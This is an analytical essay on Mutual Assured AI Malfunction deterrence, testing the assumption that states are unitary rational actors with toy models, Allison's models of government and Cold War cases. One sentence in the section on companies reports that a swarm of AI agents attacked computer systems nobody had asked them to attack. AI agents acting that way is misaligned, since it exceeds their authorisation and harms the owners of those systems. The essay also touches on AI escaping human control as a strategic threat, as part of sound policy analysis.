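# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the objection that states are not unitary rational actors

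## What MAIM proposes and what it assumes about states

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between great powers. Each would hold back from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) introduced the idea. It was written by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would devastate it in return.

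Much of the criticism since then has concerned spying, targets and escalation. Another objection is that MAIM treats the United States or China as a single decision-maker weighing gains and losses, while real decisions come out of agencies, companies, individual leaders and domestic politics. How much this weakens the argument depends on which steps assume a single decision-maker, so this section sets out the steps first.

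### How the deterrence is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues address three dangers: a state that turns superintelligence into military dominance, terrorists who use advanced AI for attacks that only a great power could once carry out, and an AI system that escapes human control. Their strategy has three parts. Nonproliferation keeps chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and rogue regimes, competitiveness keeps a country from falling behind, and MAIM deals with the race itself. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at the American policy research organisation RAND and a critic of the scheme, calls MAIM the linchpin. That seems right, since the other two parts do little to stop a rich and determined state from racing.

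The reasoning starts with a rival noticing a bid for dominance. The authors think this feasible because frontier AI needs very large data centres, and because intelligence agencies can spy on the people who work in them. What they most want to deter is an intelligence recursion: fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks later gave this as an example of a red line, a stated threshold that triggers a response when a state crosses it. He expects a recursion to take months, long enough for outsiders to see it and disrupt it. (Abecassis reproduces the remark in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critical essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

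The rival then has to judge the project a threat to its survival. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it will, because the racing state will either lose control of its AI, which endangers everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. The threat of domination depends on a gap in capabilities. A rival that always stays only slightly behind has much less reason to attack, so the argument depends on an intelligence recursion, or something like it, to turn a short lead in time into a large advantage in power.

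Next, the rival threatens sabotage or carries it out. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls any such attack on an AI project a maiming attack. Finally, the racing state, which can foresee all of this, concludes that the race is not worth starting, so that "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly". This last step makes MAIM a form of deterrence rather than just mutual sabotage.

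The attacks MAIM proposes form an escalation ladder, an ordered list of increasingly severe actions that rivals can recognise. It runs from espionage through covert sabotage and overt cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, with wider hostilities against non-AI targets at the top. According to MIRI's essay, the ladder gives a state under attack chances to back down before the damage becomes serious, and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure works before trying a harsh one. The lower rungs work by denial, which means making the race likely to fail, while wider hostilities work by punishment, which means leaving the racing state worse off even if its project succeeds.

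Readers have disagreed about whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that the paper blurs the two. An appendix says that the paper describes MAIM and does not advocate it, although it also gives advice on how to keep MAIM stable. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) likewise treat sabotage as an impulse states will have anyway, which the right measures can turn into deterrence. The objection that states are not unitary rational actors applies mainly to the forecast, because predicting what states will do requires a theory of how they decide.

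In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney assigned probabilities to the forecast, with the United States as the racer and China as the saboteur. He estimated a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the US alone built superintelligence. Given that expectation, he estimated a 60 per cent chance or so of Chinese attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then about a 60 per cent chance that the US would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 per cent. This figure combines threats that work with attacks that actually happen, so it doesn't give the probability that threats alone would be enough.

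### Unitary and rational

The phrase "unitary rational actor" combines two assumptions. A state is unitary if one can treat it as a single decision-maker with one set of aims and beliefs. A decision-maker is rational if it chooses the option with the best expected result, given its aims and beliefs.

Neither implies the other. A dictator who decides everything alone, and starts a race in a rage, makes for a unitary state and an irrational one. The reverse case takes a little more setting up. Suppose, to invent an example, that three ministers must choose between racing openly, racing in secret and halting:

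- The defence minister ranks secret first, then open, then halt.
- The trade minister ranks open first, then halt, then secret.
- The foreign minister ranks halt first, then secret, then open.

Each minister has consistent preferences, but two of the three prefer secret to open, two prefer open to halt, and two prefer halt to secret. These majority preferences form a cycle, so what the government does depends on the order of the votes. Because the state as a whole has no ranking, a foreign threat can only work by influencing individual ministers.

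A rational state can still be misinformed, and can race because it wrongly believes its rival is bluffing. According to MIRI's essay, deterrence does not even require perfect rationality, only that the target take some account of costs and consequences. That standard is sensible, and it answers the simplest version of the objection, which is only that nobody is perfectly rational.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat states as unitary mostly through their wording. They write that states "will not sit by quietly" while a rival races, and that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage, as if each state were a single actor that notices, fears and acts. Each step of their argument depends on this assumption more than it first appears to. In the state threatening sabotage, the agency that detects a recursion, the officials who judge how dangerous it is and the leader who orders an attack must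 all act as one. In the state running the AI project, whoever foresees the sabotage must also be able to stop the project, which in the United States may belong to a company.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is explicit that the final step of MAIM, in which states hold back, depends on rationality. Under the heading "Preserve Rational Decision-Making", it proposes that AI powers make the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that nobody misreads a limited attack as the start of something larger. It adds that, as with MAD, states must keep destabilising AI capabilities "restricted to rational actors". The irrational actors it describes are rogue regimes and extremist groups, whose behaviour is harder to predict, and it proposes keeping AI chips out of their hands. The passage therefore divides the world into responsible states and rogues, and mostly concerns keeping these capabilities from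 the rogues. It assumes that responsible states decide rationally and, apart from the advice on clear signals, does not discuss how they come to do so.

Elsewhere, *Superintelligence Strategy* departs from this assumption. It recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expressed the view that losing to the adversary was worse than risking nuclear war, and warns that similar thinking could lead officials in an AI race to tolerate a real risk of losing control of the technology. Here the decisions are made by officials rather than states, and competitive fear is driving them. This need not be irrational, since someone who truly prefers death to subjection can take that gamble and still be choosing the best expected result by their own values. But those values come from ideology and fear, and they may change with the people in office.

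### A small model

A toy model, invented for illustration, shows where the assumptions sit. A state can race or hold back. Holding back is worth 0, a successful race is worth 100, and a race that ends in sabotage is worth −50. Write *p* for the chance of sabotage. The expected value of racing is then

100(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 100 − 150*p*,

which is above 0 only when *p* is below 2/3. A rational state races if it puts the chance of sabotage under two in three, and otherwise holds back.

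Unity enters as the single set of payoffs and the single *p*. Rationality enters as the comparison, and as the state's acting on it. The *p* that counts is the one the racing state believes in, whatever the true chance may be. (Karl Mueller takes up perception in a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.)

*p* is the probability that the rival notices the project, decides to attack it and succeeds. If the chances of these steps are 90, 90 and 80 per cent, each given the ones before, *p* is about 65 per cent. That is just under the threshold, so the state races, which shows that deterrence can fail even when each step is likely.

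The same calculation applies to the "Better dead than Red" official. Suppose that official values holding back at −50, expecting to end up dominated by the rival. Racing is then better whenever 100 − 150*p* is above −50, or *p* is below 1. A government of such people could be unitary and calculate perfectly, and it would still race unless sabotage were certain.

### Who has raised the objection

Several critics have said that real governments do not behave like the state in this model, usually in a sentence or two while arguing about something else. The fullest version is in MIRI's essay, which says that "domestic political pressures, specific leadership psychologies, or a perception of impending crisis" could produce decisions that look irrational or reckless from outside. The essay adds that because private firms drive AI development, a government may let them forge ahead for fear that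 any interference would spoil its chance of winning. This passage comes near the end, in a discussion of the last of seven conditions for successful deterrence, and the essay's main complaint is about red lines.

Wildeford and Delaney give politics one short paragraph, in which they write that political factors "may avoid a rational response". An American president, they suggest, might refuse a sensible settlement with China because opponents would call it giving in to blackmail, or accept a bad one because the public does not want a war. Writing alone, Delaney says that he treats the two countries as "unified actors making coherent decisions". He finds this somewhat accurate for China but grants that it fits the United States less well, because many independent companies make the key choices there. He argues that Washington would probably take firmer control once Chinese attacks began. That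 is plausible, but the change would come late for deterrence, which is supposed to work before any attack. His estimate does take some account of the objection, since one reason he gives for putting the probability of Chinese attacks no higher than 60 per cent is that starting them may be "psychologically and institutionally difficult".

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophy paper, adds that MAIM works only on stakeholders who already believe in it, and that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". But the paper makes its own case against racing with payoff tables for an "Agent A" and an "Agent B", so it also treats each side as a single actor, as is common among MAIM's critics. A two-player table is a reasonable starting point, as long as later analysis examines who the players are.

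No international-relations scholar appears to have fully stated the objection as it applies to MAIM. That is a little odd, because they would be the natural people to do so, and the field has had rival models to draw on since Graham Allison compared them with the unitary rational model of government in his study of the Cuban missile crisis. Lonergan (2025) seems to come closest, in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. She names MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI, then lists things that can undermine deterrence in general, including strategic culture, individual psychology and misperception. She also observes that firms may have different interests from the governments that need their cooperation, and that the real target of a deterrent threat may turn out to be a firm. But MAIM is only her opening example, and most of the essay concerns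 AI as it exists now.

### Objections that would hold for perfectly rational states

Most of the published case against MAIM would stand even if every state were a unitary rational actor. Of the seven conditions in MIRI's essay, only the last concerns whether the target responds to incentives. The other six concern red lines, the credibility of the threat, and whether the threatened harm outweighs what the target stands to gain. Counting these other problems as part of the objection that states are not unitary rational actors would make that objection look stronger than it is.

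Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to how close a country is to superintelligence, since new algorithms can matter as much. For example, DeepSeek's R1, which needed far less infrastructure than its US counterparts, surprised American officials and developers in January 2025. He adds that progress may come in spurts too quick for spies to follow, and across many laboratories at once. In the model, these problems lower the first factor in *p*, the chance of noticing a rival's progress, even if everyone acts rationally. Arnold himself reasons about what a "rational state" would allow, and he calls it rational for China to spread false information about its own progress to avoid sabotage.

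He also worries about the opposite mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for racing and attack. The toy model left out this risk by giving restraint a value of 0. If *q* is the chance that a state suffers sabotage although it is not racing, restraint is worth −50*q*, and the chance of sabotage needed to deter racing rises from 2/3 to 2/3 + *q*/3. With *q* at 20 per cent, that is about 73 per cent. As the economist Thomas Schelling argued and Lonergan repeats, a threat deters only if the target believes that complying will keep it safe.

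Unclear red lines affect the rival's decision to act. MIRI's essay warns of "salami slicing", in which each new model speeds up AI research a little but no single increment looks worth a war. A model trained to be good at programming also becomes better at AI research, whether or not anyone intended it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of maiming can force rivals to accept inspections, but the essay argues that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Delaney's partial answer is that vagueness weakens a threat without necessarily destroying it. Nobody has defined exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia still behaves more cautiously than it would if nobody ever fired.

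Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with MAD feature by feature and find MAIM weaker on retaliation and attribution. A nuclear power knows who has attacked it and can be nearly sure of hitting back, whereas a state dealing with AI-enabled attacks may not know who launched them or whether it can respond. Weak attribution seems both to help and to hurt MAIM, since a saboteur whom nobody can identify has less to fear, but the victim has nobody to bargain with. Their point about escalation is harder to answer. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might rationally accept the risk of American superintelligence rather than risk nuclear retaliation.

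Sabotage may also fail to stop a project, because its owners can repair or move what the attacker damages. MIRI's essay reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace. The essay concedes that this is a limited sample. Role-play is also weak evidence about real attacks.

The most awkward point for MAIM comes from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the original paper. Sabotage, they observe, costs a racing state little more than halting would. A country that halts has no superintelligence, and a country whose project its rivals have wrecked has no superintelligence either, plus some broken equipment. In the model, if sabotage costs *L* instead of 50, the state races whenever *p* is below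 100/(100 + *L*):

| Cost of sabotage to the racer (*L*) | The state races if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| 200 | 33% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 1 | 99% |

As the extra loss shrinks, the threshold approaches certainty, which no intelligence service or cyber command can promise. Mazarr, looking back on the commentary, adds that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it.

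In the top row of the table, the threatened harm is much worse than the loss of the project, so even a modest chance of sabotage deters. But such a threat involves the upper rungs of the ladder, where attacks reach beyond AI, and MIRI's essay regards this kind of punishment as far more dangerous than denial. It also requires much more of the state making the threat. An intelligence agency might degrade a training run without many people knowing, but wider hostilities need a leader to order them and a government to carry them out.

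## Governments as collections of agencies, and the companies that build AI

### Allison's three models

The classic account of how governments divide up such work is Allison's (1969) *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. In October 1962, American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy blockaded the island until Moscow agreed to remove them. Allison explained these events three times, each time with a different model of government.

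His first model, rational policy, is the unitary rational actor. An analyst using it explains a state's action by finding a goal that would make the action sensible. In the second model, organisational process, most of what a state does comes from its agencies' standing routines. Leaders can start or stop a routine, but they can rarely get an agency to do something new at short notice. In the third, bureaucratic politics, officials with different interests bargain over decisions, and the result may be something none of them would have chosen. Officials tend to "stand where they sit", as the National War College's *Theories and Models of Decision Making* puts it, meaning that their views follow from their posts.

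Soviet behaviour at the missile sites is hard to explain with the first model. The Soviet Union shipped the missiles in secret, then built the launch sites without camouflage and in the same layout as its sites at home, which American photo analysts already knew. A single planner who wanted secrecy would have hidden the sites, and one who wanted the Americans to see them wouldn't have hidden the shipments. Allison argued that different organisations did the two jobs. Intelligence services handled the shipping, while the crews in Cuba followed procedures written for the Soviet Union, where nobody had thought camouflage necessary. This was a persuasive inference, but he had no Soviet records to check it against.

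The political scientist Scott Sagan later studied the records of American nuclear forces for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to find out whether disciplined organisations with enough backups can run hazardous technology almost without accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued instead that very complicated and tightly linked systems sooner or later fail in ways nobody planned for. Sagan found many more close calls than the optimistic view would predict. On 25 October 1962 a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the alarm was wired wrongly and sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped the planes by driving onto the runway.

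Early critics said Allison had overlooked the president's power. Stephen Krasner, in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), pointed out that a president picks the senior officials, decides whom to listen to and can overrule any of them. He argued that routines settle matters only where the president isn't paying attention, and that what gets attention depends on the president's own values. Krasner also objected to the theory's political implications, because it lets leaders blame their failures on the bureaucracy.

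Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of all three models and concluded that they needed substantial reformulation. They thought Allison had made the rational model too easy to refute by leaving out uncertainty, conflicting goals and the moves of other players. They argued that simple routines need not produce rigid or stupid behaviour, since an organisation can combine many simple rules and act more cleverly than any of its members. They also argued that the bargaining model included so many factors that it ruled out very little, and that it treated the president as one player among several in what is really a hierarchy.

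Krasner's point seems the most important one for MAIM. A national leader would pay attention to a rival's bid for superintelligence, so we should not expect junior officials to quietly block an attack that the leader wanted. But Kennedy followed the Cuban missile crisis very closely, and fighters still nearly took off from Wisconsin because of bad wiring. Leaders also can attend only to what some agency has noticed and reported to them.

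### From detection to attack

The toy model above put the rival's response into a single number, *p*, the chance that it notices the project, decides to attack and succeeds. Most of the politics is in the word "decides". Splitting it in two gives four steps, here with invented chances:

| Step | Bodies involved if China is the saboteur | Bodies involved if the US is the saboteur | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
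| Notice the project | Ministry of State Security, military intelligence | CIA, National Security Agency | 0.9 |
| Agree that it is a threat | The same agencies, technology ministries, Party leadership | The same agencies, Pentagon, State Department, White House staff | 0.8 |
| Authorise an attack | The Party leader, as head of the Central Military Commission | The president, or the defence secretary for some cyber operations | 0.7 |
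| Carry it out successfully | Cyberspace Force, Ministry of State Security, missile forces | Cyber Command, CIA, armed forces | 0.8 |

The probability that every step happens is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.40, which is well below the 2/3 needed to deter. Racing is then worth about 40, compared with 0 for holding back. Deterrence can therefore fail even when each step is likely and nobody in the chain is irrational or disobedient.

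Allison's bargaining model applies best to the second step. A technology ministry that wants to keep buying foreign chips has a reason to read ambiguous evidence calmly, while a cyber command may be alarmed by it because it wants a larger budget. His organisational model is more useful for the third step, because leaders mostly choose among options that agencies have already planned. In 1962 the White House was interested in a small air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force offered a plan for hundreds of sorties that would also hit many other targets, and wouldn't promise to destroy every missile. By Allison's account, this helped push Kennedy towards the blockade.

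Multiplying the four figures is correct if each is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. If they are instead averages over many possible projects, and the steps are not independent, the chance that all four happen could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. It would be 0.2 if no two steps ever fail on the same project, and 0.7, just enough to deter, if the failures overlap as much as possible.

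Failures probably overlap to some extent, because the same evidence convinces everybody. If half of all projects are blatant, with chances of 1, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9 at the four steps, and half are ambiguous, with chances of 0.8, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.7, the averages are the same as in the table. The chance of successful sabotage is then 0.81 for a blatant project and 0.16 for an ambiguous one, or 0.49 overall. The split matters more than the overall figure because the racing state knows which kind of project it is running. The threat deters it from blatant projects but leaves it free to try ambiguous ones. Hendrycks and Khoja might accept this, because they want threats to push states away from especially risky methods such as an intelligence recursion. But pushing states toward ambiguous projects only helps if those projects are also safer.

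Many separate actors can also raise the chance of sabotage. If two rival states each have an independent 0.40 chance of wrecking a project, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.64, and with three rivals it is nearly 0.8. A second agency of the same government would raise the chance less than a second state would, since agencies of one government share intelligence and answer to the same leader.

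Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics who doubt that states would have the foresight to act this way. They argue that spies and cyber commands "do not need much excuse" to watch a rival's AI development or prepare attacks on its data centres, because that is their job even when little is at stake. They add that many American security analysts already understand the strategic importance of AI, and that one should assume Chinese analysts do too.

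The reply is convincing about the first step and at least the technical side of the last. Treating both as certain raises the chance of sabotage from 0.40 to 0.56, which is still too low. If the analysts' awareness settled the second step too, the chance would be 0.70, barely enough for deterrence to work. The outcome would then depend on whether the leader authorises the attack, which the reply doesn't address, since a mandate to prepare an attack is not permission to launch one. The reply supports the claim that states will be able to attack, but it doesn't show that anyone at the centre of government will control when they do. Agencies that routinely prepare attacks, without needing much excuse, may make that control harder.

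### Attacks that nobody ordered

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, raises the worry about the person who "doesn't get the word", which also comes from the missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 an American U-2 got lost and strayed over Soviet territory during a routine flight to collect air samples near the North Pole, which nobody had thought to cancel. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it. Kennedy reportedly remarked, in coarser language, that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. Khrushchev complained to him the next day that the Soviet side could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

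A state's cyber unit, spying inside a rival's AI data centre, might accidentally break the cooling system. The rival would probably assume that the state's leader had ordered the damage, and might attack in return.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a worse case, in which a state considers firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes that its rival is training its most advanced system there, perhaps because the rival has started hiding its work. They think this could become more likely over time, because better security may rule out covert sabotage and cyberattacks and leave missiles as the only threat. That would at least move the decision from the agencies to the leader, which ought to reduce the number of attacks that nobody ordered. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also say that an unrestrained race raises the risk of nuclear escalation, and that they can't tell which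 risk is greater.

Unauthorized and mistaken attacks weaken deterrence because they also hit states that are holding back. In the toy model, they raise *q*, the chance that a state is sabotaged even if it doesn't race, which makes racing harder to deter. A government with loose control over its agencies can therefore fail at deterrence in two ways, by missing real projects and by making restraint less safe.

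An incident similar to the mistaken strike nearly occurred at sea in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report indicated that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. It circulated across the US military and immediately caused alarm, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

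CNN relied on four anonymous sources, so some details may prove wrong. As reported, nobody acted without orders, and a check did work, though very late. The problem was that the later bodies relied on the first one's mistake, so their agreement added little evidence. The same dependence between steps that makes sabotage of a blatant project more likely can also bring a state close to attacking over a false alarm. A report that a data centre was running an intelligence recursion would probably be harder to check than one about a ship's cargo.

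### The Chinese bomb

*Superintelligence Strategy* cites the American deliberations over China's nuclear programme between 1960 and 1964 as a precedent for preventive sabotage. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed them from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. The Kennedy administration made a huge effort to find out what China was building. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing the facilities or sending in covert paramilitary teams, and his aides and CIA officials discussed preventive action with senior officials from Taiwan.

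In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. The historians Burr and Richelson think Kennedy wanted to explore joint action, by military means if necessary, but Lawrence Freedman doubts he had anything specific in mind. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

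Agency interests don't all favour restraint. In October 1963 the State Department completed a study that found no need to change existing policy, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it well. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) credits the study with preventing such a war. This can be read as bureaucratic resistance, and diplomats who argue against bombing are certainly taking the position their agency's interests would predict. But in *The Perils of Proliferation* (1994), Sagan argued that military officers tend to favour preventive war more than civilians do.

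The study, however, was based on an ordinary weighing of risks and benefits. It predicted that the United States would keep an overwhelming nuclear advantage even if China built intercontinental missiles, and that the bomb's direct military value to China would be to deter attacks on Chinese territory. An attack risked a war, and the Americans could not be sure they had found every target they would need to hit. They expected the first Chinese device to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium.

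Cost-benefit reasoning seems to explain most of the outcome. A careful unitary actor with the same information could easily have made the same choice, and there is little sign that a president wanted to attack and his agencies refused. The agencies influenced the decision through the estimates they supplied. The change of president probably mattered too, since Kennedy seems to have been keener to act than Johnson.

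That weakens the case as evidence for the objection, but the case offers little support for MAIM either. The United States noticed the programme, worried about it, looked for partners and then let it go ahead. China's leaders knew that an attack was possible and built the bomb anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that a Chinese bomb left American superiority intact, whereas a rival's superintelligence would end it. This distinction is fair, but it also makes the case a poor precedent for what states would do about superintelligence.

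### Companies as well as agencies

The competing organisations in Allison's models are part of the government. The leading American AI developers are not, so the president can't dismiss their chief executives as he or she could a defence secretary. Lonergan, who warned that the real target of a deterrent threat may be a firm, compares the problem with cyberspace, where many of the actors are not governments. Great powers have struggled to deter malicious activity in cyberspace in general, although they have had more success deterring specific attacks in particular contexts.

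MIRI worried in its essay that a government might let its companies forge ahead, but in September 2026 the companies asked to slow down and the president resisted. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed the idea within nine hours. The next day President Trump played down the need for checks and said that he didn't want to give up the American edge over China, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress was divided and inactive. A Chinese analyst trying to work out that week whether the United States meant to race would have found no single answer.

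The companies had also committed to less than the headlines suggested. Amodei's plan has three steps, and the only one Anthropic adopted on its own was to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. The second step includes limits on the rate of progress. It needs agreement among companies and, because of legal obstacles, government help with some measures. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the laboratories could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and planned stock market listings all give them reasons not to.

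None of this is evidence that MAIM already works. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, and neither was foreign sabotage. One was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The other was that AI had begun to play a growing part in building its successors, at Anthropic and across the industry. This is a step towards an intelligence recursion, though it falls short of one. Companies took that step during ordinary competition, without any government deciding to start a race.

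A foreign government can find it hard to interpret restraint by companies. *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, described the calls as a manoeuvre to keep market dominance and pointed out that the same firms were still adding computing power and releasing new models. Chinese officials may privately think otherwise. But MAIM depends on rivals recognising restraint, and these calls for restraint came from companies that could not speak for the American state.

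Companies may be easier to deter than states in one respect. Rehman and colleagues objected in a RAND commentary that sabotage would leave a racing state little worse off than halting would. That is less true of a company, which could halt its most advanced research and keep selling its existing models, but would lose that income if an attacker wrecked its data centres. In the toy model, this means a larger *L*, so a lower chance of sabotage is enough to deter. A threat aimed at the companies might therefore work where one aimed at the US government would not. The government could undo this effect, though, by promising to defend the data centres or pay to rebuild them, and a president determined to stay ahead of China would have good reason to do so.

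## Leaders' beliefs and domestic pressure

Whether a leader races also depends on what they expect the rival to do, and they can be wrong. Suppose sabotage is 80 per cent likely but the leader puts it at 50 per cent. In the toy model, racing then appears to have an expected value of 100 − 150 × 0.5 = 25, so the state races, although the true expected value is 100 − 150 × 0.8 = −20. Deterrence fails even though the rival is able and willing to attack.

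This mistake seems easier to make about AI sabotage than about nuclear weapons. A state can test a missile to show rivals that it works. But if it revealed how it could break into a data centre, the owner would fix the vulnerability, so the state has to hide the best evidence that its threat would work.

### Fears that may not match the technology

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that stability depends less on how fast artificial general intelligence (AGI) approaches and what it will really do than on what decision-makers believe about those things. By AGI, he means AI that outperforms humans at a broad range of important tasks and can improve itself. The volume's editors summarise his chapter as a distinction between strategic reality and perception.

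Mueller points out that Chinese leaders may not want to attack American AI projects. They might let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect China to use the technology better, or they might doubt that the US government could control a system built by a private company. If the US government also believed that Chinese leaders did not want to attack, it would have little reason to fear sabotage.

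Leaders can also be too frightened of a rival's AGI. In the same volume, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also add decoys. Even near-perfect missile defence would not stop other forms of retaliation, such as smuggling a small warhead into the attacker's country.

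Even if Fearon is right, a Chinese leader could believe that American AGI was about to make China's missiles useless, and could order an attack for that reason. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon criticizes loose speculation by remarking that if one may imagine any capability the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy is to try to destroy all such work everywhere. A frightened leader might accept that reasoning and act on it.

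Exaggerated fear can strengthen or weaken MAIM. It makes a rival readier to attack, which raises *p*, but the racing state's leader has probably heard the same forecasts and may overestimate the value of winning. If a successful race is worth *W* instead of 100, the state races whenever *p* is below *W*/(*W* + 50). This threshold is 67 per cent when *W* is 100, 80 per cent when *W* is 200, and 50 per cent when *W* is 50. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, though he admits that companies seeking investment have a louder voice than the government.

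### Wishful thinking

Robert Jervis, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein collected the classic psychological criticism of deterrence in *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985). One of their main concerns was motivated misperception, in which a leader who badly needs a policy to succeed finds reasons to believe that it will. Lebow's example was Argentina's military government, which was in economic trouble and facing protests when it seized the Falklands in 1982, after persuading itself that Britain would not fight for them. Stein studied Egypt, which attacked Israel in 1973 although it was militarily weaker. President Sadat found it intolerable to leave the Sinai in Israeli hands, so the prospect of a hard war did not deter him.

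The toy model treats payoffs and beliefs as separate, but wishful thinking connects them. A leader who finds restraint especially painful is also likely to underestimate the chance of sabotage. This weakens MAIM's main remedy for misperception, which is clearer communication, including an escalation ladder that both sides understand. Clear signals should correct an honest mistake, but a leader who needs to believe that the rival is bluffing can dismiss them.

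These are mostly studies of failed deterrence, and scholars argued in 1989 about how much such cases can prove. They at least show that experienced leaders with a great deal at stake have made the mistake.

### Whether groups correct their leaders

One might hope that a cabinet or a politburo would catch a leader's errors. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this with three large group experiments, covering three biases that tend to push people towards conflict:

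- People who are losing, or fear losing, take bigger risks.
- The more something hurts them, the likelier they are to think that somebody did it on purpose.
- They think less of a proposal when it comes from an opponent.

The online experiments compared groups that varied in diversity and hierarchy. Harvard's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022) reports that neither difference reduced the biases. Joshua Kertzer, the lead researcher, said that groups didn't seem to decide significantly better than individuals, and that they may be even more willing to take risks when facing losses.

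All three biases could matter in an AI race. A government that thinks it is falling behind may gamble on a reckless training run or an attack. It may mistake an accidental cooling failure in a data centre for sabotage, or reject a fair inspection plan because its rival proposed it. In a state considering sabotage, the same biases raise *p*, which helps deterrence, but they also raise *q*, the risk of attack for a state that is holding back.

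The study is good evidence that discussion alone doesn't remove these biases. Its participants were not officials with careers to protect and intelligence staff to consult, so it is weaker evidence about how a real security council behaves. Jonathan Renshon, a political scientist who has written about hawkish biases, told Hodder in *Willing to War* that he did not think they were the main explanation for decisions to go to war. Beliefs, ideology and material limits also matter a great deal.

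### The price of backing down

A leader who sees the danger correctly may still race, because stopping would be politically damaging at home. Political scientists call the domestic political damage from backing down from a public position an audience cost. Fearon's 1994 paper *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* gave the idea its standard form. In his model of a crisis, each side can attack, back down or escalate, and backing down does a leader more political damage the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who keeps escalating therefore signals that he or she is probably not bluffing. Fearon argued that democracies may send such signals more convincingly because their leaders answer to stronger audiences. But both leaders can escalate so far that each prefers war to backing down.

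To put this into the toy model, suppose a leader who holds back pays a political cost *B*, so that restraint is worth −*B* instead of 0. The state races when 100 − 150*p* is greater than −*B*, which means when *p* is below (100 + *B*)/150:

| Political cost of holding back (*B*) | The state races if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| −40 (the public rewards restraint) | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 1.00 |
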